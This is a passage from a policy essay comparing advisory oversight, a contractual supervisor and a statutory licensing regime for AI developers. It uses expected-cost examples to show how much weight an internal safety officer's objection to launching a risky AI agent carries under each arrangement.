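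If oversight is only advisory, the officer writes to the chief executive and tells the board. An outside evaluator agrees and may publish its findings. The chief executive guesses there is a 10 percent chance of bad publicity that would cost $100 million in lost business, an expected cost of $10 million. The fix costs more, so the launch goes ahead without it. The officer can resign, or report the danger to the state attorney general if it is severe enough, but neither will necessarily stop the launch.

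Now suppose the developer has signed a contract like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, enough competitors have signed for the halts to apply, and the agent is capable enough to need clearance. The officer's objection goes into the decision record, where the supervisor reads it. If the developer's answer is poor, the supervisor can halt the launch.

That doesn't automatically make the chief executive listen sooner. If a halt costs the same $15 million as fixing the agent voluntarily, the chief executive may as well go ahead with the launch and hope the supervisor does nothing. But a halt the day before the launch also wastes the marketing and annoys customers. If that halt would cost $40 million, fixing the agent early is cheaper on average once the chance of a halt is above about 38 percent, and the officer may win the argument before the supervisor has to act.

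The developer could also leave the contract, and if leaving would cost it less than $40 million, the supervisor's threat is ineffective. If the developer would lose its insurance, its cloud provider or a few large customers, it will probably stay. The officer's influence therefore depends on companies whose staff have never met the officer and may not care about the passwords.

Under a statute like the one Wills proposes, the developer can't leave supervision and still legally train large models in that country. Ignoring the supervisor's order for an eight-week delay would put the developer's licence at risk. If the licence is worth $10 billion, a 0.15 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss equal to the cost of the fix. If the law also requires the developer to notify the supervisor when it dismisses the officer, the chief executive has to explain any sudden replacement. Of the three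 arrangements, this one puts the officer in the strongest position, provided the supervisor acts.

But the supervisor might not act. It may have too few people to read the test results, or decide that 6 failures in 300 don't meet its standard of evidence. A court may suspend its order, or a government that wants the country to stay ahead in AI may tell it not to block the launch. The officer may then be worse off than with no supervisor, because the chief executive can tell the board that the supervisor saw the officer's memo and raised no objection.
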